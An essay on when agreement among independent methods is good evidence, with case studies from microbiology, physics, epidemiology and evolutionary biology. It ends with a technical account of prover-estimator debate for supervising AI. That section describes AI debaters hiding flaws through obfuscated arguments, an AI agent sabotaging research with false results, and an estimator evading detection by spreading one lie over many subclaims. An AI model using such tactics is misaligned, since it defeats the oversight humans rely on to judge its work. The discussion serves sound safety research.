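Hudson's general objection is that scientists who have a reliable method gain little from less reliable ones. Whether this is true depends on how good the methods are. Suppose that a good method errs 1 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent, that their errors are unrelated, and that the claim starts at even odds. A positive result from the good method raises the odds to 99 to 1. If the weak method agrees, the odds rise to 396 to 1, and the chance of error falls from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. If it disagrees, the odds are still about 25 to 1 in favour. Hudson is therefore right that a weak method should not overrule a good one, but agreement from a weak method can remove most of the remaining risk of error.

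In the 2026 paper, Hudson goes further and denies that using diverse methods to reach the same result has any advantage. He argues, among other things, that conditional independence makes support too easy to obtain. He holds that if a claim is true, two runs of an experiment are conditionally independent, however similar. A scientist could then raise the claim's probability close to its maximum by repeating one mediocre experiment with trivial changes, which would be absurd.

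Similar runs of an experiment usually share any hidden bias, so they are not conditionally independent. Hudson recognises that shared causes are the problem. They are also why scientists look for a method that works differently.

Hudson replies to Salmon that the taxi might have a trick number plate, in which case witnesses with normal eyesight would all agree and all be wrong. More witnesses would not expose the error, but the taxi company's records might, because a false plate does not change them. The example is therefore a good objection to relying on the number of witnesses, but not to relying on varied evidence.

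Hudson prefers what he calls a coherence argument, in which different methods establish different properties of a thing. If something tastes sweet, is whitish inside and has a crunchy texture, it is probably an apple. Similarly, Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter added facts that were hard to fit into an Earth-centred universe. Asking more people why they believed in such a universe would have added nothing. Hudson's approach is a good guide to what to investigate. But the taste, colour and texture are all evidence for the single claim that the thing is an apple, so an investigator still has to ask whether something else, such as a pear, would produce all three.

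The best reply to Hudson is that scientists usually need other methods to check whether their favourite method is reliable. They can calibrate a microscope on an object of known size, but somebody has to measure that object in another way first. After calibrating the microscope, they may reasonably rely on it alone for everyday work.

### The bacterial mesosome

Philosophers have tested these views on the mesosome, a bacterial structure that turned out not to exist in healthy cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folded membranes inside bacteria. They named these membranes mesosomes and suggested that they helped cells divide, among other functions. Cells cannot survive the vacuum of an electron microscope, so biologists first preserved them, usually with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide. During the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers who froze bacteria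 very quickly without these chemicals found few or no mesosomes. Most biologists concluded that mesosomes were artefacts of preparation.

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness could not account for this change of mind. Several techniques, including some early work with freezing, had shown mesosomes, so biologists who followed the rule of trusting agreement should have gone on believing in them. The philosopher Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that agreement should be judged by how the techniques differ, not by how many there are. In her view, the techniques that showed no mesosomes relied on more varied assumptions, so the rule gave the right answer.

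Hudson disagreed with both in 1999. He thought microscopists had hardly used the rule. They had argued about which preparation was reliable, and rejected the older one because they had reason to believe its chemicals disturbed the membranes.

Hudson's account fits the microscopists' arguments better than a count of techniques does. But in one of the most persuasive experiments, researchers compared frozen bacteria with and without a chemical preservative, and saw many more mesosomes in the bacteria with it. That comparison belongs to the last step of Wimsatt's procedure, which is to explain why a result appears under some conditions and not others. By varying the methods and tracing the cause of the disagreement, the researchers learned that one method was unreliable. The case therefore counts against trusting agreement on its own, but not against robustness analysis as Wimsatt described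 it.

### When the evidence disagrees

Microscopists could settle their dispute because they found out why their methods disagreed. Jacob Stegenga objects that scientists often cannot do this. Philosophers have used robustness to tell real phenomena from artefacts, choose among data and defend the view that science describes reality, among other tasks on a list of Stegenga's that Soler and colleagues report. Robustness can do none of this when lines of evidence on the same question disagree, which is called discordance. Stegenga thinks discordance is common. Some results contradict each other, while others, such as an experiment on animals and a survey of patients, are hard to compare. He argues that scientists have no agreed rule for combining them.

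The lifetime of the neutron is a good example, because the evidence is unusually precise and easy to compare. A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. In the bottle method, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many remain at different times. If n₁ remain at time t₁ and n₂ at a later time t₂, the lifetime is

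(t₂ − t₁)/ln(n₁/n₂).

In the beam method, physicists count the protons that appear as a beam of neutrons passes through a detector, then divide the number of neutrons in the detector by the number of decays per second.

CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the most precise averages for the neutron lifetime as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds from beam experiments and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds from magnetic bottles. The difference is about five times its estimated uncertainty, far too large to blame on chance. Silagadze's *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026) reports that the discrepancy was still unexplained in November 2026.

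The beam and bottle methods seemed to agree on the neutron's lifetime until they became more precise. *NEUTRON'S LIFETIME* (2021) reports that their results began to disagree about 15 years earlier. The measurements in the Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE* show that some of the previous agreement came from two bottle experiments around 1990. These gave about 888 seconds, close to today's beam value, but physicists later corrected one result to 882.5 seconds and withdrew the other.

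Small faults could produce the present difference. If the true lifetime is 877.8 seconds, a beam experiment would give 888.1 if it missed about 1.2 per cent of the protons. If the true lifetime is 888.1 seconds, a bottle would give 877.8 if it had a leak so slow that a neutron took about 21 hours on average to escape. Both methods might also be right if about 1 per cent of neutrons decay into something other than a proton, because the bottle would then measure the total lifetime while the beam counted only the ordinary decays. But Silagadze reports that experiments and observations of neutron stars severely limit many versions of this idea, and that other measurements of the neutron, combined with standard theory, favour the bottle value.

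The treatment of these results also illustrates Stegenga's point about rules. The Particle Data Group (2017), which compiles the accepted properties of particles, included a beam result in its average of 880.2 ± 1.0 seconds. It measured the disagreement with χ², which is calculated by dividing each result's distance from the average by that result's error, squaring these numbers and adding them up. For six results, χ² should be about 5, but it was 18.2, and the beam result alone contributed 11.2. The group therefore multiplied the error on the average by √(18.2/5), or 1.9. The Particle Data Group (2020) left out the beam result and gave an average of 879.4 ± 0.6 seconds. The current average, from bottle experiments alone, is 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, and including the beam result would make it 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds.

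Both choices are defensible, and neither explains the disagreement. But Stegenga's objection matters less for some conclusions than for others. Either choice gives nearly the same average, and both methods put the lifetime between 14.6 and 14.9 minutes. The claim that a free neutron lasts a little less than 15 minutes is therefore robust, although a claim about its lifetime to the nearest second would not be.

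Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*, tried another method, using a beam but counting electrons instead of protons. To avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer, they hid the true value of one key quantity from themselves until they had settled their methods. They measured a lifetime of 877.2 seconds, with an uncertainty of about 4 seconds, which agrees with the bottle experiments. But the four versions of their experiment disagreed by more than chance would explain, for reasons they could not identify. One gave 870.9 seconds and another gave 884.8.

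The early universe provides another estimate, because a longer neutron lifetime would have left more neutrons to form helium. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) uses a measurement of that helium to infer a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds. This also favours the bottle experiments' result, but it assumes that the standard account of how the first nuclei formed is correct. These two results rely on almost none of the equipment used in the bottle experiments, so a fault in the proton-counting experiments is the more likely explanation for the disagreement, though nobody has found one.

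### Triangulation in epidemiology

Physicists at least know which way the most likely faults would push each result. A leak makes the neutron lifetime measured in a bottle too short, and missed protons make the lifetime measured in a beam too long. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have based a method on this kind of knowledge.

In *Triangulation in Aetiological Epidemiology* (2016), Deborah Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith recommend answering a causal question with at least two approaches, and preferably more, whose main biases are unrelated. They also recommend that researchers say in advance which way each bias is likely to push the result. Approaches are most useful when their biases push in opposite directions. Suppose one study can only exaggerate a risk and finds an increase of 50 per cent, while another can only understate it and finds 30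 per cent. Apart from chance, the true increase lies between 30 and 50 per cent.

In *Robust Research Needs Many Lines of Evidence* (2018), Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith warned that repeating a study with the same design may only make a wrong answer look better established.

Research on alcohol and stroke shows how the method works. In many ordinary studies, moderate drinkers have fewer strokes than non-drinkers, while heavy drinkers have more. Both comparisons may be biased. Some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were already ill, which would make moderate drinking look protective. Heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke, and if researchers do not fully allow for this, heavy drinking will look more harmful than it is.

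Researchers can also compare people by the genes they inherited. Many people in East Asia have variants that make alcohol unpleasant by causing a toxic by-product, acetaldehyde, to build up in the body, so they drink much less. Illness in later life cannot change a person's genes, so this comparison is not distorted by sick people who stop drinking. It could still be biased in another way. If acetaldehyde itself damaged blood vessels, it would raise the risk of the people who drink least and so hide some of the harm from alcohol.

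In 2019 Iona Millwood and colleagues published both kinds of comparison for a study of about 500,000 adults in China. In the ordinary comparison, men who drank about 100 grams of alcohol a week had a lower risk of stroke than non-drinkers or heavier drinkers. In the genetic comparison, the risk instead rose steadily with the amount that men's genes led them to drink. Each additional 280 grams a week raised the risk of stroke from a blocked artery by 27 per cent and of stroke from bleeding in the brain by 58 per cent.

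The two approaches agree that heavy drinking causes strokes. Their biases cannot easily explain this agreement, because smoking would exaggerate the harm in the ordinary comparison, while acetaldehyde would hide it in the other. The approaches disagree about moderate drinking, for which only the ordinary comparison shows a benefit. Illness among some non-drinkers can explain this difference.

The genetic result would still be misleading if the variants affected stroke risk other than through drinking. Millwood and colleagues could check this because the women in the study carried the same variants, but few of them drank. Among the women, the variants had no clear relation to stroke.

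## When has agreement been misleading?

In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists published mathematical models of group selection, in which some groups of organisms last longer or start more new groups because of the traits of their members. A population of slow breeders, for example, might survive where fast breeders would exhaust their food. But within any one population, selection among individuals favors fast breeders, because they leave more offspring. Almost all the models implied that group selection would matter only under extreme conditions that are rare in nature. The models came from different biologists and mostly made different simplifications, so the result looked like one of Levins's robust theorems. Wimsatt used it as his main example of pseudo-robustness.

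In the mid-1970s the biologist Michael Wade tried group selection on flour beetles. In one set of populations he used the largest to start the next round, and in another he used the smallest. In a third set he did not select among populations, and selection among individuals reduced their average size from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. The first two sets soon differed greatly from the third. Wimsatt reports that group selection could overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

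Since the models had implied otherwise, Wade went back to twelve of them and found five assumptions that many of them shared:

- A single gene controls the trait.
- Migrants from all the groups mix in a common pool before they found new groups.
- Groups differ in how long they last but not in how many migrants they send out.
- Differences between groups arise mainly by chance.
- Individual selection opposes group selection.

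Each model used at least three of these five assumptions, and five models used all of them. According to Wimsatt, the assumptions are all biologically unrealistic, and each one by itself makes group selection look weaker than it is.

The common pool shows how a harmless-looking simplification can do this. Suppose that half the groups contain only slow breeders and half only fast breeders. If the 16 founders of each new group all come from one old group, the new groups will differ as much as the old ones did. If the founders come from a common pool, about four new groups in five will contain between 6 and 10 slow breeders, and the variance between groups will fall by 94 per cent, leaving very little variation for group selection to act on.

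Wimsatt did not think prejudice could explain the shared assumptions, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. He blamed a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Biologists had known since R. A. Fisher's work in 1930 that evolution would almost stop if offspring blended their parents' traits. The common pool blends the traits of all the groups at once, but someone who isn't thinking of groups as things that reproduce can easily miss this. In a later chapter of Soler and colleagues' book, Wimsatt recommended checking a model's assumptions at the neighbouring levels, such as by asking what a simplification about individuals implies about groups.

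Wade's beetle experiments showed that the agreement of twelve models had been a poor reason to dismiss group selection. Biologists still dispute how important group selection is in nature.

### Kelvin and the ages of the Earth and the Sun

In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling and how long the Sun had been shining. He assumed that the Earth had begun as molten rock and had since lost heat by conduction through solid rock. Miners knew that the ground gets hotter with depth. As the Earth cools, this increase becomes more gradual, so its present size gives an age:

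t = T²/(πκG²),

where T is the starting temperature, G the increase in temperature with depth, and κ a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock. With T at about 3,900 °C, G at 36.5 °C per kilometre and κ at 37 square metres a year, t is 98 million years. Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years because he was unsure of the properties of rock at high temperatures.

Kelvin estimated the Sun's age from the heat that matter releases as it falls together under gravity. If the Sun were uniformly dense, shrinking to its present size would have released enough heat to keep it shining at its present rate for about 19 million years. Because the Sun is denser at its centre, it could have shone for longer. Kelvin concluded that it had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

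Other methods later gave similar figures. In 1899 the Irish geologist John Joly divided the sodium in the oceans by the amount that rivers add each year and got 80 to 90 million years. The Earth and the Sun are in fact about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin had assumed that the Sun and the Earth were both using up a store of energy that nothing replenished. He did not know that the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, or that radioactive elements heat the Earth. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that radioactivity would have changed Kelvin's answer for the Earth very little, and that his real mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior does not move. Hot rock slowly rises from great depths and keeps the ground near the surface hotter than conduction alone would, so the planet looks younger than it is. Joly's estimate was too low because sodium also leaves the oceans,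 for example in salt deposits. The three results agreed partly because of a shared assumption and partly by luck.

The correction came from a new branch of physics. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium constantly gives off heat, which showed that matter contained a source of energy Kelvin had not accounted for. In 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood used the slow decay of uranium into lead to date minerals, and got ages of about 400 million to 2.2 billion years. Physicists worked out how the Sun produces its energy in the late 1930s.

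### Hormone therapy and the heart

During the 1980s and 1990s many studies compared women who took oestrogen after the menopause with women who did not. Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz reviewed these studies in 1991 and found that the women who took it had 44 per cent less coronary heart disease, or 50 per cent less in the studies with the strongest designs. Oestrogen also improves cholesterol levels, which was a plausible mechanism for the effect. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart.

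The Women's Health Initiative tested this by assigning 16,608 women at random to take either a placebo or oestrogen combined with a second hormone, a progestin. In 2002 the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because breast cancer had increased among the women on hormones. Those women had also had 29 per cent more coronary heart disease than the placebo group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 63 per cent. The final analysis put the increase at 24 per cent. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on the heart.

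In the earlier studies, women and their doctors had decided who took hormones. Suppose 2 per cent of health-conscious women and 6 per cent of other women develop heart disease over some period, and 70 per cent of hormone users but only 30 per cent of non-users are health-conscious. Then 3.2 per cent of users and 4.8 per cent of non-users develop the disease, so users have a third less heart disease even though the hormones do nothing. Researchers tried to allow for such differences but could adjust only for what they had measured. Linda Humphrey and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found no clear protection in the studies that had adjusted for social and economic status.

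Many of the studies also compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who were not. In the trial, the increase in heart disease was greatest in the first year. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones might well stop taking them, and a study that recorded hormone use only every two years could then miss the connection. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the largest studies, the Nurses' Health Study, by comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not, and the apparent halving of the risk disappeared. The new users had 42 per cent more heart disease in the first two years and 4 per cent less over the whole period, although chance could explain either difference.

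Researchers still disagree about how much of the original error came from the kind of women who took hormones and how much from the way the studies counted them. They also disagree about whether hormones protect women who start soon after the menopause, since the women in the trial were 63 on average. But the old studies consistently exaggerated the benefit because nearly all of them compared women who had chosen to take hormones, and had kept taking them, with women who had not.

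### The constants of physics

Physicists attach a stated uncertainty to each measurement, so others can later check how often the true value fell outside it. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) compared old values of the constants with much better modern ones. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the stated range around the recommended speed of light excluded the modern value. The recommended values of several other constants, including the electron's charge and mass, had similar problems.

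Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same overconfidence in measurements of nuclei and particles. As physicists improved their measurements of the neutron's lifetime, their errors shrank, but not in proportion to their stated uncertainties. One reason for such overconfidence is that experimenters often estimate their error from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions, as Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. If the apparatus always reads too low, the observations will agree with one another and the estimated error will be small.

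Early measurements of the electron's charge agreed with one another but shared an error. Robert Millikan measured the charge by watching charged drops of oil move through air, and published a very precise value in 1913. According to Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, Millikan and his current and former students confirmed this value over the next decade. But they all needed the viscosity of air to calculate the size of a drop from the speed of its fall, and Millikan's figure for the viscosity was 0.4 per cent too low. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 1.5, so it came out 0.6 per cent too low. Henrion and Fischhoff note that this error was three times the stated uncertainty.

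Physicists developed an X-ray method in 1928 that did not depend on air. The first result came from a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where Millikan had made his 1913 measurement. It agreed with Millikan's value, but results from other researchers did not. By 1936 new measurements of the viscosity of air had explained the difference.

The speed of light is more troubling because the methods really were different. These are some of the values that Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, discusses:

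| Year | Source | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson, rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson, electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel, electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson, electrically modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1942 | Birge, recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen, radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
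| 1949 | Aslakson, radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand, electrically modulated light | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, so the value recommended in 1942 was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. A result that Albert Michelson published in 1927 was much closer. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, gives it as 299,796 ± 4 km/s. Physicists abandoned a good value for a worse one, and several experiments then supported their choice.

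Raymond Birge, who had recommended the 1942 value, offered an explanation in 1957. A new experiment usually has many faults, and its first results are far from the accepted value. The physicist corrects faults until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Suppose the accepted value is 16 km/s too low, and a new apparatus has three faults that lower its reading by 10, 15 and 20 km/s. Once the physicist has corrected the first and last, the result is 15 km/s too low. That is within 1 km/s of the accepted value, so the physicist stops without finding the remaining fault.

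Caution about publishing can also produce misleading agreement. In Scientific American's *G-whizzes disagree over gravity*, the physicist James Faller said that investigators may, for fear of being wrong, wait many years before publishing a value of the gravitational constant that disagrees with earlier ones.

During the Second World War, engineers who guided aircraft by radar found that their distances came out wrong unless they used a higher value for the speed of light. Carl Aslakson met the same problem when he used radar for surveying. He rechecked his equipment and calculations, then used known distances on the ground to work out the speed. Isaac credits the correction mainly to greater precision. Precision was necessary, since nobody could have noticed an error of 16 km/s with an instrument that was uncertain by 50 km/s. But the 1935 experiment was also reported to be more precise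 than any before it, which is why other physicists trusted it. The radar surveyors also had distances measured without using the speed of light.

Sometimes nobody finds the shared error. Henrion and Fischhoff mention six measurements, made before 1973, of how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate results differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained why.

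### Warnings and corrections

People could have noticed some sign of each of these errors earlier. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, showed that if heat moved more easily through the Earth's interior than through its crust, the planet could be billions of years old. In 1899 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin asked whether anyone knew enough about atoms to rule out an unknown source of heat in the Sun. Kelvin had written in 1862 that the Sun could not last many million years longer without "sources now unknown to us".

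The warning about hormones came in 1987, when Diana Petitti and colleagues reported that women who took oestrogen also had fewer deaths from accidents, suicide and murder, causes that hormones could hardly affect. This suggested that the users differed from other women in ways the researchers had not measured, and the same differences might have protected their hearts.

Measurements of the speed of light agreed suspiciously well. The four experimental values from 1935 to 1941 give a χ² of about 0.13, whereas independent errors of the stated size would give about 3. Such errors would produce agreement this close only about 1 per cent of the time. Birge later calculated that a larger set of eight results had agreed, on average, twice as well as their stated errors implied. Bailey cites a similar warning from the statistician Harold Jeffreys that results which differ only as much as chance predicts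 may share most of their systematic errors. Close agreement might also mean that the experimenters had overstated their uncertainties, but anyone who suspects a shared error can at least test for it.

These warnings are much easier to recognise now than they were at the time. Perry and Chamberlin had objections but no better measurement of the Earth's age, and a critic can always say that an unknown process might exist. In the group selection case, though, the assumptions were written down in the models. Anyone could have listed them side by side, but as far as Wimsatt reports, no one did until the beetle results gave them a reason to.

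More evidence of the same kind would usually have made matters worse. Another model with a common pool would have agreed with the first twelve, and an observational study of a million women would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In 1893 the geologist Clarence King used new measurements of how rock melts under pressure to refine Kelvin's calculation, and got 24 million years. Kelvin accepted this result, though it was further from the truth than his original figure. The speed of light is a partial exception, because Erik Bergstrand got the right answer with a more precise version of an old method. He used the same kind of light-modulating device as Anderson and Hüttel, but sent the light over several kilometres.

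A different method did not always help either. Joly's sodium method did not depend on the flow of heat, but its result still seemed to confirm Kelvin's. The evidence that exposed each error did not depend on whatever had caused it. Randomisation removed the link between a woman's health and her choice to take hormones, the X-ray measurements did not use Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air, and the decay of uranium does not depend on how fast the Earth cools. Schupbach recommends this kind of test in his account of robustness, but in most of these cases the investigators had not designed the test to eliminate the rival explanation. Curie and Laborde, for example, were studying radium, and the radar engineers were trying to guide aircraft.

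Physicists can now guard directly against the error Birge described by analysing their data blind, as Fuwa and colleagues did when they hid a key quantity from themselves while measuring the neutron's lifetime. Isaac describes a measurement of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, at Fermilab in the United States. An outsider secretly altered the rate of the experiment's clock, and six teams analysed the data with further secret changes of their own. Blind analysis would have prevented physicists from stopping when their results matched the accepted speed of light, but Millikan's students could have analysed their drops blind and still used the wrong viscosity.

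All these cases are famous because the agreement failed, so they show how scientists can be misled but not how often. Bailey studied a broader sample of 40,526 measurements of 3,228 quantities, from medicine to particle physics. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations less than one time in a million. The actual rate was rarely below 1 per cent and sometimes above 10 per cent. The rate could be below 0.1 per cent when the measurements used similar instruments under similar conditions, which Bailey attributes to biases they probably shared. Even this sample can reveal an error only where two measurements disagree, so if every measurement of a quantity is wrong in the same way, they all appear correct.

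## What does prover-estimator debate require of an argument?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges a small part of the argument, and training rewards the system that wins.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one, and even an expert who read the finished paper might not notice. A second AI system with similar abilities could look for such faults and point them out to the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which an AI agent inside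 an AI company sabotages research by producing false results.

In theory, the judge has to see very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one system writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that does not follow. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation of about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and three to check it. But this assumes that the second system can always find the mistake, which real AI systems may lack the computing power to do.

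### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates they ran between people, mostly about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

The prover-estimator paper gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors quickly. A dishonest prover claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both systems know that exactly one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which one, because finding the range that contains the factor would be a step towards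 factoring the number.

An opponent who picks a range at random finds the false subclaim 1 per cent of the time. If the prover then divides that range into 100 smaller ones, and does the same again in the next round, the opponent has a one in a million chance of picking the range with the error in all three rounds, and so loses almost every time despite knowing that the prover is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics debates worried them more, because the obfuscated arguments looked like honest ones. Two of the honest arguments had already reached about 30 steps when less than half of each was written out, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side. Checking one step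 rarely tells the two kinds of argument apart, because every step of an honest argument is right and so is nearly every step of an obfuscated one.

They also gave a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks and asserts a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater can then use the false ones to support its answer without knowing which ones are false.

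Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough that someone could find even a single flaw in it, or robust enough to be correct "unless it has many flaws".

### One round of the debate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent is called the estimator because it only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

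The prover begins by answering the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The protocol then draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and the prover receives a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer. After that, each round has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
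2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It may make one probability depend on the answers to other subclaims.
3. The protocol draws an answer to each subclaim with these probabilities and combines the answers by an agreed rule, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference is in the other direction. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
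4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draws. The stakes grow each round, so the human judgement counts most.

If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 30 per cent, an honest prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 90 per cent for the claim, the prover gains 0.6 of the stake on average. The estimator can prevent this by choosing probabilities that also imply 30 per cent. But the correct answers to the subclaims would imply 100 per cent, so at least one of the estimates is wrong, and the prover can pursue that subclaim.

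The same rules deal with a dishonest prover who claims that the large number is prime. The estimator gives this claim a probability of 0, and gives each of the 100 ranges an equal chance of being the one that contains the smaller factor. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in this round. The estimator's probability that any given range contains no factor is therefore 99 per cent. If the prover picks a range, claims that 99 per cent is too low, and learns the answer, it gains 0.01 of the stake in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average it gains nothing, and it could profit only if it knew where the factor was.

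The paper proves a general version of this. For any prover strategy, the estimator has a strategy whose probabilities the prover cannot tell from the truth, so the prover gains nothing on average by being dishonest. The proof uses the correct answers to build the estimator's strategy, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. In the 2025 version of the proof, the amount required grew about fourfold with each extra subclaim in a split, which is a problem for arguments that support a conclusion with many lines of evidence.

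Replying to readers in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving acknowledged two other conditions. The method assumes that the prover and estimator have similar knowledge and abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator doesn't know about. The method could also fail if human judges make the same mistake every time, because even a complete check of every subclaim might then give the wrong answer.

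### What the honest prover needs

The July 2026 revision proves that an honest prover can win if its argument meets two conditions. One is stability. Let M be the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims, and let z* be the list of correct answers. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every random list of answers z,

if P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

If ρ = 4, for instance, and each subclaim is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, the conclusion flips at most 4 per cent of the time. This must be true however the errors are related. So ρ cannot be less than 1 unless the subclaims make no difference to the conclusion, because the subclaims that decide it might all fail in the same 1 per cent of cases.

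The other condition is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it proposes. Irving pointed out in the same discussion that stability would be too easy to obtain without this condition. Mathematicians know how to rewrite a problem so that a lot of redundant evidence bears on the answer, but the prover may be unable to work out what that evidence is.

If a decomposition with d levels meets both conditions throughout, the honest prover's expected reward is at least

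1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. The unit is the stake in the final round, so with ρ = 4 and three levels the guaranteed reward is 1/256.

This figure depends on how fast the stakes grow. Count the levels downwards from d, so that the person judges a claim at level 0, and let the stake at level k be 1/ρ^k. Write e(k) for the estimator's error about the claim at level k, meaning the distance between its probability and the correct answer. The prover always pursues the subclaim with the largest error, e(k−1). Because the split is stable, the estimates for the subclaims imply an answer within ρ × e(k−1) of the truth. The prover's expected gain at level k is therefore at least

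[e(k) − ρ × e(k−1)]/ρ^k = e(k)/ρ^k − e(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

If the estimator reduces the prover's reward at one level by making its subclaim estimates worse, the reward at the next level rises by the same amount. In the sum over all the levels and the human judgement, every term cancels except e(d)/ρ^d. The opening reward adds (1 − e(d))/ρ^(d+1). The total is smallest when e(d) is 0, so the estimator does best by telling the truth from the start, and the prover then receives 1/ρ^(d+1).

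### How an estimator could escape

Without stability, the estimator can break up one large lie into many small ones. Suppose an honest prover splits a true claim into 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover finds no inconsistency and gains nothing. Each subclaim has a probability of 99 per cent, so the estimator is only 1 percentage point from the truth on each, and it can shrink the error again in the same way in the next round.

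These are the probabilities that an honest estimator gave when the prover was lying about the large number. Their consistency alone does not show which of the two systems is honest.

The table compares this argument with one in which every split has a ρ of 4. It gives the smallest error the estimator can have on the subclaim that the prover pursues, if it starts with a complete lie and avoids any inconsistency on the way down:

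| Stage | 100 necessary subclaims per split | Splits with ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 100% | 100% |
| After one split | 1% | 25% |
| After two splits | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| After three splits, when a person judges | 0.0001% | 1.6% |

If the developer has set the stakes for ρ = 4, the estimator loses 1/256 by telling the truth. With the stable argument, it loses 1/64 by lying, four times as much. With the 100 necessary subclaims, it loses only 1/1,000,000 by lying, so it does better to lie. The developer could set the stakes for ρ = 100 instead, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be 1/100,000,000, far too small a signal to train on.

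This weakness harms completeness, the honest prover's ability to win, but not soundness, because a dishonest prover gains nothing on average whether or not its argument is stable. A developer can therefore use the protocol without knowing in advance which questions have stable arguments. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one when there is no stable argument, although it would be of little use if that happened for a large share of the questions that matter.

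Completeness also requires only one stable decomposition, and the prover chooses it. If five experiments support a claim and any three would be enough, the prover can present all five. It does not matter that someone could also defend the claim with one long chain of reasoning from a single experiment.

### Could another protocol do without stability?

Li and colleagues show that ρ equals what computer scientists call fractional block sensitivity, which gives a way to calculate it. Each subclaim gets a weight, and the weights in any set of subclaims whose failure would flip the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. When 100 subclaims are all necessary, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 100.

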